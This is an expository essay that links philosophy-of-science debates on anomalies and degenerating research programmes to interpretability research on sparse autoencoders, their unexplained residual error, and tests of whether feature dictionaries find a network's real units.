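The number of additions scientists make to a theory is an unreliable sign of whether it is broken. Ptolemaic astronomers added hardly any circles for centuries, but they were wrong that the planets move on circles around the Earth. Pauli added a new kind of particle to save the conservation of energy, and he was right. Counting the quantities that scientists have to set using the anomaly itself is more informative. Fitting a separate dark matter halo to each galaxy takes at least two such quantities per galaxy, while the neutrino had to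 account for the missing energy and momentum together.

When repairs conflict, at least one of them is wrong, but the theory may be fine. Hall's exponent failed for the Moon, which counted against his law, not against Newton's. Scientists can also make progress with a theory that contradicts itself. Niels Bohr's early theory of the atom was inconsistent, and Lakatos defended Bohr for setting the inconsistency aside and continuing to develop the theory.

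Newton's theory was inexact all along, but the lack of a rival protected it for decades. Some readers take Lakatos to mean that scientists should never give up a theory until they have a better one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions this reading, because he seems to have considered it reasonable to abandon Marxism without another theory of where capitalism was heading. Whether people can give up a theory without a replacement depends on what they use it for. Astronomers needed Newton's law to calculate orbits, so they had to keep using it, but they did not have to believe it was exact.

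### Do the criteria work only afterwards?

Feyerabend's main complaint about Lakatos was that he set no time limit for abandoning a degenerating programme. A programme that looks degenerate may be about to recover, so its supporters can always ask for more time. If Lakatos did set a limit, Feyerabend could repeat Lakatos's own argument against dropping a theory after one failure: "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?" In Lakatos and Musgrave's collection, Feyerabend concluded that Lakatos's standards were a "verbal ornament" without a time limit.

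Lakatos replied that his criteria were for appraising programmes, not for advising scientists or funders. In his view, people may continue with a degenerating programme as long as they admit its record is poor. Feyerabend compared this to a police force that can call people criminals but never arrest them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lakatos's surviving letters contain no developed answer to this objection, and the problem is still open.

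Larry Laudan's *Progress and Its Problems* (1977) gives a better reply by distinguishing between accepting a theory, which means treating it as if it were true, and pursuing it, which means working on it. Scientists should accept the theory that has best solved important problems overall, but they can pursue one that is now progressing faster. Einstein's unfinished theory of 1913 did not account for Mercury's advance, so astronomers had no reason to accept it, but it was well worth pursuing. The same is true of MOND today, which works well for single galaxies but has trouble with larger systems.

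Laudan's distinction removes the need for a single deadline, because a community can accept one theory while some of its members pursue another. But a funder still needs some other way to decide how to divide a limited budget. Recent progress is only a rough guide, as the reversal over IQ shows, so it makes sense to keep some money for approaches that are currently behind.

Kyle Stanford's *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) raises a different objection. Scientists often support a theory by eliminating its rivals, which works only if the true theory is among those they have considered. Stanford argues that past scientists repeatedly failed to think of alternatives that the available evidence supported just as well and that later scientists accepted. We should therefore expect today's scientists to be overlooking some too.

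Stanford's argument applies to repairs as well as to theories, since scientists may also overlook a cause that the old theory allows. In the Bayesian example, a 10% chance of one more overlooked cause raises the probability of T after the failed search from 0.36 to 0.58. The argument is therefore a reason to be cautious both about accepting a theory as the final truth and about declaring it broken. It casts less doubt on particular findings such as Neptune, which outlasted the theory that led astronomers to it.

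### What scientists can ask while a case is open

Some of the most useful criteria concern which of a repair's assumptions still need evidence. Norton uses the term "evidential debt" for an assumption that a theory requires but has no evidence for. Charles Darwin's theory of evolution had at least two. It needed far more time than the physicist William Thomson allowed for the age of the Earth, and it needed intermediate forms that nobody had found. Darwin could only reply that nobody knew how fast species change, or knew enough about the Earth's interior to be confident of its age. Geologists later found that the Earth is billions of years old. Seeliger's repair needed a certain quantity of dust near the Sun, and Freundlich showed that there was too little. Unlike a superthread, Darwin's and Seeliger's debts were specific enough to investigate.

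Scientists can ask the following questions without knowing how a case will end:

1. Would the instrument or the method of analysis produce the same pattern by itself? Spencer Jones answered this for the Moon's residual by comparing it with those of Mercury and the Sun.
2. What else should the proposed cause do, and how likely is it that the search would have found it? A search as careless as Challis's can miss a planet that is there.
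3. How many quantities did scientists set using the anomaly, and do the same values work elsewhere? Brown could reject Hall's exponent for this reason 12 years before anyone had a better theory.
4. Can all the accepted repairs be true together? If they cannot, it is worth finding out whether one repair is wrong or whether every version of the theory runs into the same conflict.
5. Which successes would a replacement have to reproduce? Scientists can draw up this list before any replacement exists, and it also shows which parts of the old theory they can safely go on using.

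Researchers can also decide in advance what result would make them stop. This does not answer Feyerabend's objection in general, since no single deadline suits every science, but it keeps them from extending a particular search indefinitely. The limit should depend on the quality of the search as well as its length. Ten years of looking for Vulcan with a telescope too weak to see it would be weaker evidence against the planet than one good night with a better telescope.

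## What do feature dictionaries claim about neural networks, and what do they leave out?

A feature dictionary implies an ontological claim, that a neural network's activity is really built from the directions in the dictionary. Existing dictionaries leave much of that activity unexplained. The unexplained part is far from random, and some researchers now study it in its own right.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

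A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a series of layers. For each token, every layer produces an activation, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. In some parts of the network, each number is the output of a unit called a neuron. If every neuron responded to one recognizable thing, researchers could learn what a network represents by labelling its neurons one at a time.

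Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things. One neuron might respond to both French text and mentions of dogs. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys the usual explanation, which Elhage and colleagues proposed in 2022. A space of 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another. If a network represents more features than that, which is called superposition, some of their directions must overlap, and reading off one feature will also pick up traces of others. This does little harm to the network's performance as long as the features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs.

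In the simplest case, two features share a single number:

h = f₁ − f₂

Here f₁ and f₂ are the features' strengths, which are never negative. The readout estimates f₁ as h when h is positive and f₂ as −h when h is negative, and sets each to zero otherwise. These estimates are wrong only when both features are present. If each feature appears independently on 1% of inputs, both are present on one input in 10,000. The cut-off at zero is essential because a purely linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

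Polysemantic neurons do not prove that a network uses superposition. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features along the two diagonals of its activation space. Both neurons respond to both features, even though the feature directions are at right angles.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If activations are sums of a few directions from a long list, it may be possible to recover the list from a large number of examples. Researchers usually attempt this with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which approximates an activation h as

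h ≈ Dz + c

Each column of D is one direction in the dictionary, z lists how strongly each entry is active, and c is a constant offset. Typical dictionaries have between 16,000 and a million entries, of which perhaps 60 are active on a given token. The autoencoder calculates z from the activation:

z = σ(Wh + b)

where W and b are learned numbers and σ sets small or negative values to zero. Training adjusts W, b, D and c to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over many activations:

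‖h − Dz − c‖² + λS(z)

The first term is the squared length of the residual. S(z) measures how much of the dictionary is in use, for example by adding up the strengths or counting the active entries, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Some versions have no penalty and keep only the k largest strengths. The autoencoder learns its features without being given a list of them. Researchers label each latent afterwards, often with the help of another language model, by looking at texts on which it is active.

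A small example has three features in two dimensions, with directions 120° apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Let c be zero, and let the encoder measure how far h extends along each direction and set negative results to zero.

| Features present, each at strength 2 | Activation h | Strengths z | Reconstruction | Share of squared length missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | (2, 0) | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0) | 0 |
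| first and second | (1, 1.73) | (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.87) | 25% |
| all three | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0) | nothing to miss |
| third, with d₃ left out of the dictionary | (−1, −1.73) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 100% |

When the first two features are both present, the dictionary contains the right directions, but the encoder gets their strengths wrong. A slower method that searched for the best combination would find the correct strengths, 2 and 2. When d₃ is missing from the dictionary, no encoder could help. In the third row, the most awkward case, all three features are present but cancel, and the residual is zero even though the autoencoder has found none of them.

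The penalty itself causes an error. Suppose only the first feature is present, S(z) is the sum of the strengths, and λ is 0.4. The loss is then (2 − z₁)² + 0.4z₁, which is smallest at z₁ = 1.8, so training pushes the estimate to 10% below the true strength of 2. Researchers call this shrinkage, and newer designs largely avoid it.

### Five assumptions

Researchers who treat the entries of such a dictionary as the network's features rely on five assumptions.

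| Assumption | Meaning | How it could be false |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | the contributions of different features add up | some information may not take the form of a sum of directions |
| One-dimensional | each feature has one direction and a strength | days of the week appear to lie on a circle |
| Sparse | only a few features are present at a time | some information may be present on every token |
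| Confined to one layer | each layer's activations can be analysed separately | a network may build up a feature over several layers |
| Identifiable | training finds the network's own features | different dictionaries may fit equally well |

One can accept some of these assumptions without the others. For instance, the weak form of the hypothesis holds that only some of a network's features are linear. Training an SAE also requires auxiliary assumptions in Duhem's sense, such as that the dictionary is large enough, that the training text is varied enough and that the encoder picks the right entries. A large residual shows that at least one of these assumptions, main or auxiliary, is false, but some may be false even when the residual is small. A small residual is especially weak evidence for identifiability, for the same reason that a good fit with many epicycles was weak evidence that planetary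 motions were made up of circles.

### Three quantities called "dark matter"

Researchers who study neural networks use "dark matter" to mean the residual itself, whereas astronomers use it to mean a proposed cause of a residual. Shi and colleagues point out that neural network researchers have used the term for three different quantities.

One measure of what a dictionary leaves out is unexplained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the dictionary fails to reproduce. It was at most 35% for dictionaries of three sizes trained on a middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet.

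Another measure is the share of influence that passes through error terms in a circuit graph, a diagram of how features affect one another and the output on a single prompt. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) drew such graphs with a cross-layer transcoder. A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it imitates what part of a layer computes instead of reconstructing an activation. In the cross-layer version, each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. When they replaced the corresponding parts of an 18-layer language model with this transcoder, the resulting model's most likely next token matched the original's only half the time on a set of moderately difficult prompts.

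The graph for a single prompt includes an "error node" at each layer and token, which adds back whatever the transcoder got wrong. This makes the outputs match the original model's exactly. But like Brown's Great Empirical Term for the Moon, an error node restores agreement without explaining anything. It has no inputs from the rest of the graph, though it affects other nodes.

With a transcoder of 10 million features, 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt through features alone, and the other 39% passed through error nodes. The transcoder's average reconstruction error was only 11.5%. The two figures differ partly because errors enter at every step. On average, error nodes supplied about 20% of the input to the steps that mattered, and a typical path had 2.3 steps. If the errors were spread evenly, about 60% of the influence (0.80^2.3) would avoid them, close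 to the measured 61%.

The same rough calculation works for the transcoders that Ameisen and colleagues trained on each layer separately. Error nodes supplied 22% of the input, almost the same as before, but the paths had 3.7 steps, so the calculation gives 40%. The measured figure was 37%. So the cross-layer version did better mainly because its paths were shorter, which is an advantage only if the network really takes so few steps. Ameisen and colleagues found that it may take more on a prompt about capital cities, where the single-layer transcoders showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other from layer to layer. The cross-layer graph left this out.

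The 39% is also not a share of the model's behaviour, because the calculation ignores whether an influence raises or lowers the output. Two large influences that cancel each other both count in full. Some prompts are also much worse than the average. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware in scrambled spelling, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, and they could not trace why the model refused.

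The last quantity is the share of prompts that researchers cannot explain to their own satisfaction. In a companion study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers judged that the graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, which leaves about three quarters, though they said this was hard to quantify. The figure depends on how they chose the prompts and how much they expected from an explanation, so it can't be combined or compared with the other two.

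Error terms also matter in circuits built from SAEs. According to Shi and colleagues, Marks and colleagues looked for the latents that a small model, Pythia-70M, uses to make verbs agree with their subjects. About 100 latents accounted for most of the behaviour, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. But the circuit also included the SAE errors as extra nodes, and removing those from the network's main pathway severely disrupted the model. The 100 latents therefore described only part of the mechanism compactly and left the rest undescribed.

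A cruder test is to run a whole model on the dictionary's reconstructions. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) cites a result in which GPT-4, run this way with a 16-million-entry dictionary, predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Changing the network can reduce this loss without improving the dictionary. *Towards More Interpretable AI With Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, 2025) reports that retraining the network around a fixed dictionary removed 30 to 55% of the loss.

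### How much of the error is predictable?

The most detailed study of the SAE residual is by Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. They took published dictionaries for three open models, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and collected about 247,000 activations. On 150,000 of these they fitted linear formulas that predict the error from the activation, and they tested the formulas on the rest. The results depend on which aspect of the error one predicts:

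| What they predicted from the activation | Share of variance predicted |
|---|---|
| the squared length of the error | 70–95% |
| the error itself, with its direction | 15–72% |

The top row is about how badly the dictionary will do on a token, and the bottom row about what it will miss. The ranges cover dictionaries of different sizes and sparsities, at different layers.

We would expect both results if the error consisted largely of features missing from the dictionary. When the dictionary has no entry for a direction, that part of the activation ends up in the error, and a linear formula can recover it from the activation. A linear formula can also predict the error's squared length. For example, suppose the error consists of two missing features at right angles, with strengths 3 and 4 when present and 0 otherwise. The formula is 3 times the first feature's measured strength plus 4 times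 the second's. It gives 9 when only the first is present and 9 + 16 = 25 when both are, which is the squared length of the error in each case. The formula becomes approximate when the directions overlap slightly or the strengths vary.

The linear formula did more than correct for shrinkage, which made the dictionaries' reconstructions about 10% too short. A correction for shrinkage would point in the same direction as the activation, but the predicted errors mostly did not. Larger dictionaries also tended to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones.

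Engels and colleagues then split each error into a linear part, which their formula predicted, and a nonlinear remainder. They trained new SAEs on each part of one dictionary's error. These SAEs left 54% of the variance unexplained for the linear part and 59% for the nonlinear part, and the latents from the linear part were about 5 percentage points easier to interpret. As dictionaries grew, the linear part shrank, while in the middle layers the nonlinear part stayed about the same. Both parts harmed the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size.

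To interpret the split, they suppose that the error has three sources:

error = missing features + dense component + error introduced by the SAE

The dense component is the part of the activation that is not a sparse sum of directions. It could be noise or information in another form. Introduced error arises when the SAE learns entries slightly wrongly or gives them the wrong strengths. Engels and colleagues suggest that the linear part of the error consists mostly of missing features and the dense component, while the nonlinear part is mostly introduced error. If they are right, the nonlinear error is largely a fault of the autoencoder and gives little evidence about exotic structure in the network.

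They tested this interpretation on artificial activations, where they knew the right answer. They used a dictionary's own reconstructions as the data, removed some entries, and added known amounts of random noise either to the data, to imitate a dense component, or to the output, to imitate introduced error. Their estimates correlated with the true amounts at 0.98 and 0.90. But when they built the artificial activations from random directions, the method failed even without noise. They reply, reasonably, that random directions are a poor imitation of a language model. However, the data in the successful test were constructed as sparse sums of directions, and whether real activations have that structure is part of the question.

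Engels and colleagues kept a dictionary's entries but replaced its encoder with a slower search for a good combination of them. This reduced the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5% and left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. If the nonlinear part is a fault of the autoencoder, most of it probably comes from the entries the autoencoder has learned rather than from how it chooses among them.

### Does the error have a floor?

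Gao and colleagues, in work that Shi and colleagues summarize, found that the residual error did not seem to approach zero as the dictionary grew. A power law plus a constant fit the error best, and only the power-law term shrinks with dictionary size. If all of the error came from missing entries, a large enough dictionary would remove it.

They suggested that activations might contain an unstructured component. To test how such a component would affect the error, they trained SAEs on random numbers drawn from a bell curve, with as many dimensions as the activations of GPT-2 small. For the real activations, the error fell by about 16% each time the dictionary doubled in size (roughly a power law with exponent −0.26). For the random numbers, it fell by less than 3% (exponent −0.04). An unstructured component would therefore look much like a floor on the error, though the control does not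 show that activations contain such a component.

For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Shi and colleagues attribute to Engels and colleagues the formula

unexplained share = 0.186 + 2.708 × d^(−0.317)

where d is the number of dictionary entries. The formula implies that about 19% of the variance would remain unexplained however large the dictionary became. Nobody has measured this floor. It is the value that the curve approaches beyond the largest dictionaries anyone tested. To see how much depends on the choice of curve, take the formula's values at two dictionary sizes and draw a power law with no floor through them, 0.85 × d^(−0.104):

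| Dictionary entries | With a floor of 0.186 | With no floor |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 31% | 31% |
| 131,072 | 25% | 25% |
| 1,048,576 | 22% | 20% |
| 1 billion | 19% | 10% |

The curves differ by less than 2 percentage points at a million entries, but at a billion, one gives almost twice as much unexplained variance as the other. The data may well favour the curve with a floor, but the case for it depends on small differences among the largest dictionaries.

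Even if the floor is real, 0.186 is only what this type of SAE leaves out at one layer and one level of sparsity, and a different method might leave out less. Engels and colleagues compared dictionaries with about 60 active entries per token, and the nonlinear error fell when they allowed more. In layers away from the middle, it also fell somewhat as the dictionaries grew.

### Small components with large effects

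Variance may be the wrong measure of a direction's importance. The training loss gives more weight to directions along which activations vary a lot, but the network may depend heavily on a direction along which they vary little.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for directions by their effects instead. They asked how a small change in an activation would alter the network's final layer, at the same token and later ones. The answer is a grid of numbers called a Jacobian, which they averaged over 1,000 prompts:

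J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

The method, called the Jacobian lens, combines J with the network's last step, which turns activations into scores for tokens. This gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Changing the activations along the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely, on average, to produce that word now or later.

To represent a concept without using the lens, they then recorded the activation of Claude Sonnet 4.5 just before it answered a request to talk about that concept, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They split the result into the best combination of 16 lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for a median of only 6 to 7% of the variance.

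In one experiment, researchers told the model to think of something in a category, such as sports, and name it. Before it answered, they swapped its choice for another item from the category, such as rugby for soccer. The new item appeared among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials when they swapped only the lens parts, and in 5% when they swapped only the remainders.

The comparison is less lopsided than it sounds. Gurnee and colleagues scaled all the changes to the same size, although a component with 6 or 7% of the variance is naturally only about a quarter as long as the remainder. The experiment therefore shows that the lens part has far more effect for its size, but not what share of the effect it has at its natural size. The researchers had also chosen the lens directions for their influence on which words the model produces, so some influence on naming was expected.

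Their experiments on reasoning are less open to the second objection. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal as a spider and then give its number of legs, 8. When they swapped the lens direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6. They repeated this on 90 prompts, using representations of the unspoken step that they had again obtained without the lens. Swapping the lens part of these representations, which accounted for 10 to 15% of the variance, produced the answer that fit the new concept in 61% of cases. Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of cases, but in only 6% when they held the relevant lens directions at their original values, so most of the remainder's effect also passed through the lens directions.

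The rest of the activation still affects what the model writes. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the activation while the model was reading a Spanish passage, it called the language French but kept writing fluent Spanish.

*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, 2026) shows that the method favours directions along which small changes grow from layer to layer, stay about constant from token to token, and act similarly in different contexts. This explains why what the method picks out has large effects for its size, without the comparison with human consciousness that gives Gurnee and colleagues' paper its title. The forum post *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the method did not replicate on GPT-2, a much older and smaller model, so it is unclear how widely the result holds.

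The result shows that a dictionary could explain 90% of the variance and still leave out most of what matters for a given task, but it does not show that SAEs miss the component with the large effects. Gurnee and colleagues found that only a small fraction of SAE directions line up with the lens directions, but in a large dictionary those few might be enough. As Shi and colleagues note, nobody has tested whether an SAE's reconstruction preserves the lens part of an activation.

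A direction can also have high variance but little effect on a network's output. Braun and colleagues found that the direction with the most variance at one point in a network had no effect on the output after the first token. An ordinary SAE devoted 593 latents to that direction, while one trained to preserve the network's output used 2.

### Which diagnoses remain open?

Random measurement error, the cause usually suspected in astronomy, is the easiest to dismiss here because a network produces the same activation whenever it receives the same input, apart from rounding. Activations could still contain components that carry no useful information, and Braun's direction comes close to being one. But such components cannot be the whole residual, because both parts of the error that Engels and colleagues separated affect the model's predictions.

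Faults in the fitting certainly account for some of the residual. Shrinkage is one fault and an imperfect encoder is another, since a better encoder reduces the residual, but both effects are small in recent dictionaries. Badly learned directions, the counterpart of a wrong value for Neptune's mass, may account for more. Their effect is hard to measure because nobody knows the correct directions.

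The best-supported explanation for the residual is that dictionaries are missing entries. O'Neill and colleagues cite the example of Claude 3 Sonnet, which could list all the London boroughs even though a dictionary with 34 million entries had features for only about 60% of them. The evidence that the model represents the other boroughs comes from its answers, so it is independent of the residual.

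O'Neill and colleagues also trained SAEs only on medical text, about 195,000 examination questions and similar items. On such text, these dictionaries explained 15 to 20% more of the variance than general ones, and less of their remaining error was linearly predictable. This is expected if general dictionaries have too little capacity for specialized features. However, the comparison favours the medical dictionaries, which were trained on the kind of text used in the test, and it is weak evidence about whether a general dictionary could ever be large enough.

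Activations may also be partly made of something other than sparse, one-dimensional features within a single layer. Engels suggests in his thesis that SAEs systematically miss certain parts of activation space because the features there are dense. The apparent floor is consistent with this idea, but badly learned directions could also produce it. One test by Engels and colleagues points the other way, because the squared length of a whole activation is almost perfectly predictable from the activation itself, as it would be for a sum of many separate features.

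Larger dictionaries leave smaller residuals, which would happen either if smaller dictionaries were missing features or if some features were curved. An SAE can approximate a curve with a set of straight directions, and the approximation gets closer as entries are added. The residual would then shrink even though the new entries did not correspond to separate features in the network.

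## Do feature dictionaries find the network's own units, or only fit its activations?

A dictionary can leave a small residual without containing the network's own units, much as enough epicycles can trace almost any path. Researchers have looked for better evidence than fit by comparing trained dictionaries with partly random ones, training the same dictionary many times, and testing the method on artificial data with known features. Dictionaries pick up structure that a network acquires in training. But the training objective also favours some wrong entries over right ones, and the usual scores do not detect them.

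### Dictionaries with random directions

One way to test a dictionary is to keep part of it from learning and see how much worse it does. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, did this with 73,728-entry dictionaries for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. In one control, they fixed the dictionary's directions at random and trained only the encoder. In another, they fixed what the encoder responds to and trained the directions. In a third, they let the directions move but kept each one at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle).

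They first measured how interpretable the latents were. One language model wrote a description of each latent, and another used it to predict which texts would activate the latent. The predictions were right 90% of the time for the trained dictionary and 87% for the nearly frozen one. Shi and colleagues point out that a feature can be easy to describe in words even if the network doesn't use it.

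Other tests are harder for a dictionary to pass. Probing measures how well the best latent, or the best five, identify a property such as the language of a text. In causal editing, researchers might replace some of the latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" to try to make the model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as its language. The score averages success at changing the intended fact and success at leaving the others unchanged.

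| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probe, one latent | Probe, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that such scores cannot show that a dictionary has found meaningful features. They are right about description scores and one-latent probes. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, one will match almost any property by luck. But their main comparison uses whichever control scored best on each test, and no single control did well on all of them. When probes used five latents, the nearly frozen dictionary lost more than a third of the trained dictionary's advantage over guessing. Across the models and layers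 they tried, even the best control scored 3.0 to 7.9% below the trained dictionary on this test.

The nearly frozen dictionary is also less random than it sounds. An entry with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 to one of the network's features, while two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that such an entry has practically no chance of matching an arbitrary feature exactly, but a partial match may be enough to pass these tests. Fixing the directions completely is a cleaner control, and it lowered the causal editing score from 0.72 to 0.55.

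Causal editing distinguished trained dictionaries from random ones only at that layer. At a later layer of Gemma and a middle layer of Llama 3 8B, trained and random dictionaries all scored between 0.48 and 0.53. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, because it would leave all the other facts unchanged. So the test failed at these layers, and its results there don't show that random dictionaries are as good as trained ones.

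A test on a known circuit showed a clearer difference. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". Earlier work had identified the parts of the model that find the repeated name and copy the other one. Makelov and colleagues first built a reference dictionary by averaging the activations for each name and each word order. Swapping a single entry in this dictionary changed the model's answer as intended over 80% of the time.

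SAEs trained on the same kind of sentence did worse than this reference, but they could still change the represented word order and, to a small extent, the name. SAEs with frozen random directions did much worse than these, so the learned directions mattered. However, the frozen SAEs did about as well as ordinary SAEs trained on general web text, which often needed 32 or more changed latents to have a noticeable effect. Makelov and colleagues had not tuned their SAEs exhaustively, so better-tuned ones might have done better. Still, the test supports dictionaries trained for a narrow task more than the general ones researchers mostly want.

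### Known features and random networks

Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations, so that they knew which features an SAE should find. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and added up about 20 of them for each activation. The SAEs had the right number of entries and the right sparsity. When all the features were equally common, three of the four designs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features, and one of them found only 3. The fourth design, TopK, which keeps only a fixed number of the largest strengths, found 99.9% of the features.

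They then made some features much rarer than others, as is usual in language. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK found 43% of the features, while the other three found 7 to 9%, mainly the most common ones. Real features are neither random nor independent, so these rates may not hold for language models. But the results show that two dictionaries can fit equally well even when one has found several times as many of the true features as the other.

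Korznikov and colleagues suspect that TopK's advantage is specific to artificial data, because frozen TopK dictionaries stay competitive with trained ones on a real model. This is a weak reason by their own argument, since they judged those dictionaries by scores that they say cannot show whether a dictionary has learned the right features.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomized the network instead of the dictionary. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. In the larger models, descriptions of the latents scored about as well for the random copies as for the trained originals, but in the smallest models they scored lower for the random copies.

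Heap and colleagues suggest that an SAE may be describing a random network faithfully. Text already has a sparse structure, since most words are absent from most sentences, and a random network may pass that structure on. Consistent with this, latents in random networks tended to respond to one token or a few at every depth, while those in trained networks became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. Description scores also fell to about chance when every occurrence of a token got a fresh random input vector, which destroys the structure of the text. A good description score may therefore reflect structure in the text rather than anything the network has learned.

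### Splitting

Larger dictionaries often split a smaller dictionary's latent into several. A small dictionary may have one latent for words that begin with L, while a larger one has several, each covering some of those words. David Chanin and colleagues measured this splitting in *A is for Absorption* (2024) by testing whether adding a second latent greatly improved detection of a word's first letter. In one dictionary for Gemma 2, the second latent greatly improved detection of L but not of N. Splitting was more common in sparser dictionaries.

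Splitting would do no harm if the new latents matched finer distinctions that the network makes. Makelov and colleagues found a case where they apparently did not. Their sentences had only two possible word orders, but the SAEs often used ten or more latents to represent which order a sentence had. Each latent was active on a small set of sentences with no clear meaning in common.

To see whether the training objective could cause this, they built an example with only two things to find. Each activation is a point in 100 dimensions from one of two round clusters, centred at μ and −μ, where μ has length 2. An ideal dictionary would have two latents, one pointing at each centre. But a randomly constructed, untrained SAE with 1,000 latents had a lower loss than the ideal one at every sparsity penalty they compared.

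The reason is that the loss counts the scatter within a cluster as well as the difference between clusters:

1. The average squared length of an activation is 4 + 100 = 104, where 4 comes from the centre and 100 from the scatter.
2. The ideal latents can reproduce only the part along μ, which averages 4 + 1 = 5.
3. Among 1,000 random directions, the one closest to a given activation reproduces roughly 10.

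One well-chosen latent out of 1,000 random ones removes about twice as much error as the correct latent. This result would hold even with unlimited data, so it differs from ordinary overfitting. Trained SAEs with many latents also learned such solutions. Makelov and colleagues add that splitting is not necessarily a failure, since the best sparse description of a network might not include the distinctions people expect. That defence does not apply to the two-cluster example, where the clusters are the only structure to find.

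Makelov and colleagues found a related problem with features of unequal size. One part of the circuit represents both names in the sentence, and the features for the name that the model should output are slightly larger. The SAEs found latents for nearly all of these names. For the repeated name, the SAEs never found latents for more than 22 of the 216 names, whatever settings the researchers tried. When the researchers shrank the larger features, the SAEs found more of the smaller ones.

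### Absorption

Absorption is harder to notice than splitting, because the fit can stay perfect. Suppose a network has one feature for words that start with S and another for the word "short". Let their directions be a and b, at right angles and each of length 1. Every input with the second feature also has the first. Two dictionaries then reconstruct all the activations exactly:

| Input | Activation | Strengths with entries a and b | Strengths with entries a and (a + b)/√2 |
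|---|---|---|---|
| another word starting with S | a | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| "short" | a + b | 1 and 1 | 0 and √2 |

The second dictionary has absorbed the general feature into the specific one. An ordinary SAE encoder can compute these strengths as h·(a − b) for the first latent and √2 h·b for the second, setting negative results to zero.

Training compares the two by their loss. The squared error is zero for both, but on "short" the sum of the strengths falls from 2 to 1.41. If "short" makes up a share q of the inputs and the penalty has weight λ, the absorbing dictionary lowers the average loss by

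(2 − √2)λq ≈ 0.59λq

A penalty on the number of active latents also favours the wrong dictionary, which reduces that number from 2 to 1. Training therefore leads towards this dictionary, and the residual does not reveal the error. Anyone who labels the first latent "starts with S" will find it active on almost every word that starts with S, but not on "short".

The argument depends on one feature implying the other. If b could also occur alone, the absorbing dictionary would fail, because no sum of positive multiples of its entries equals b. But such implications are common in language, since every poodle is a dog and every Tuesday is a weekday. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin and colleagues found that wider and sparser dictionaries absorbed more, as one would expect if the sparsity penalty causes absorption and extra entries leave room for more special cases.

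### Do different dictionaries agree?

If dictionaries find the network's own units, their entries should not depend much on how many entries researchers allow. Leask and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested this in two ways. They added latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one, and some improved its reconstruction, so those latents captured information the smaller SAE had missed. They also trained another SAE on the larger SAE's latent directions and found that many of those directions were combinations of latents from a smaller SAE. For example, a latent for Einstein decomposed into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

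A small dictionary is therefore incomplete, and the entries of a large one are often compounds. Absorption would produce such compounds, since (a + b)/√2 can be decomposed into a and b. But the second test uses another sparse autoencoder and relies on its assumptions. Being able to write a direction as a sum does not prove that the network treats it as one.

Dictionaries of the same size also differ when training starts from different random seeds. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared SAEs with 131,000 latents for part of Llama 3 8B and found that only 30% of the features were shared between runs. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 entries each on one layer of GPT-2. They counted an entry as found again if another run had an entry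 with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. About 52% of the entries reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The 30% and 52% figures do not conflict, because the studies used different models, dictionary sizes and definitions of a match.

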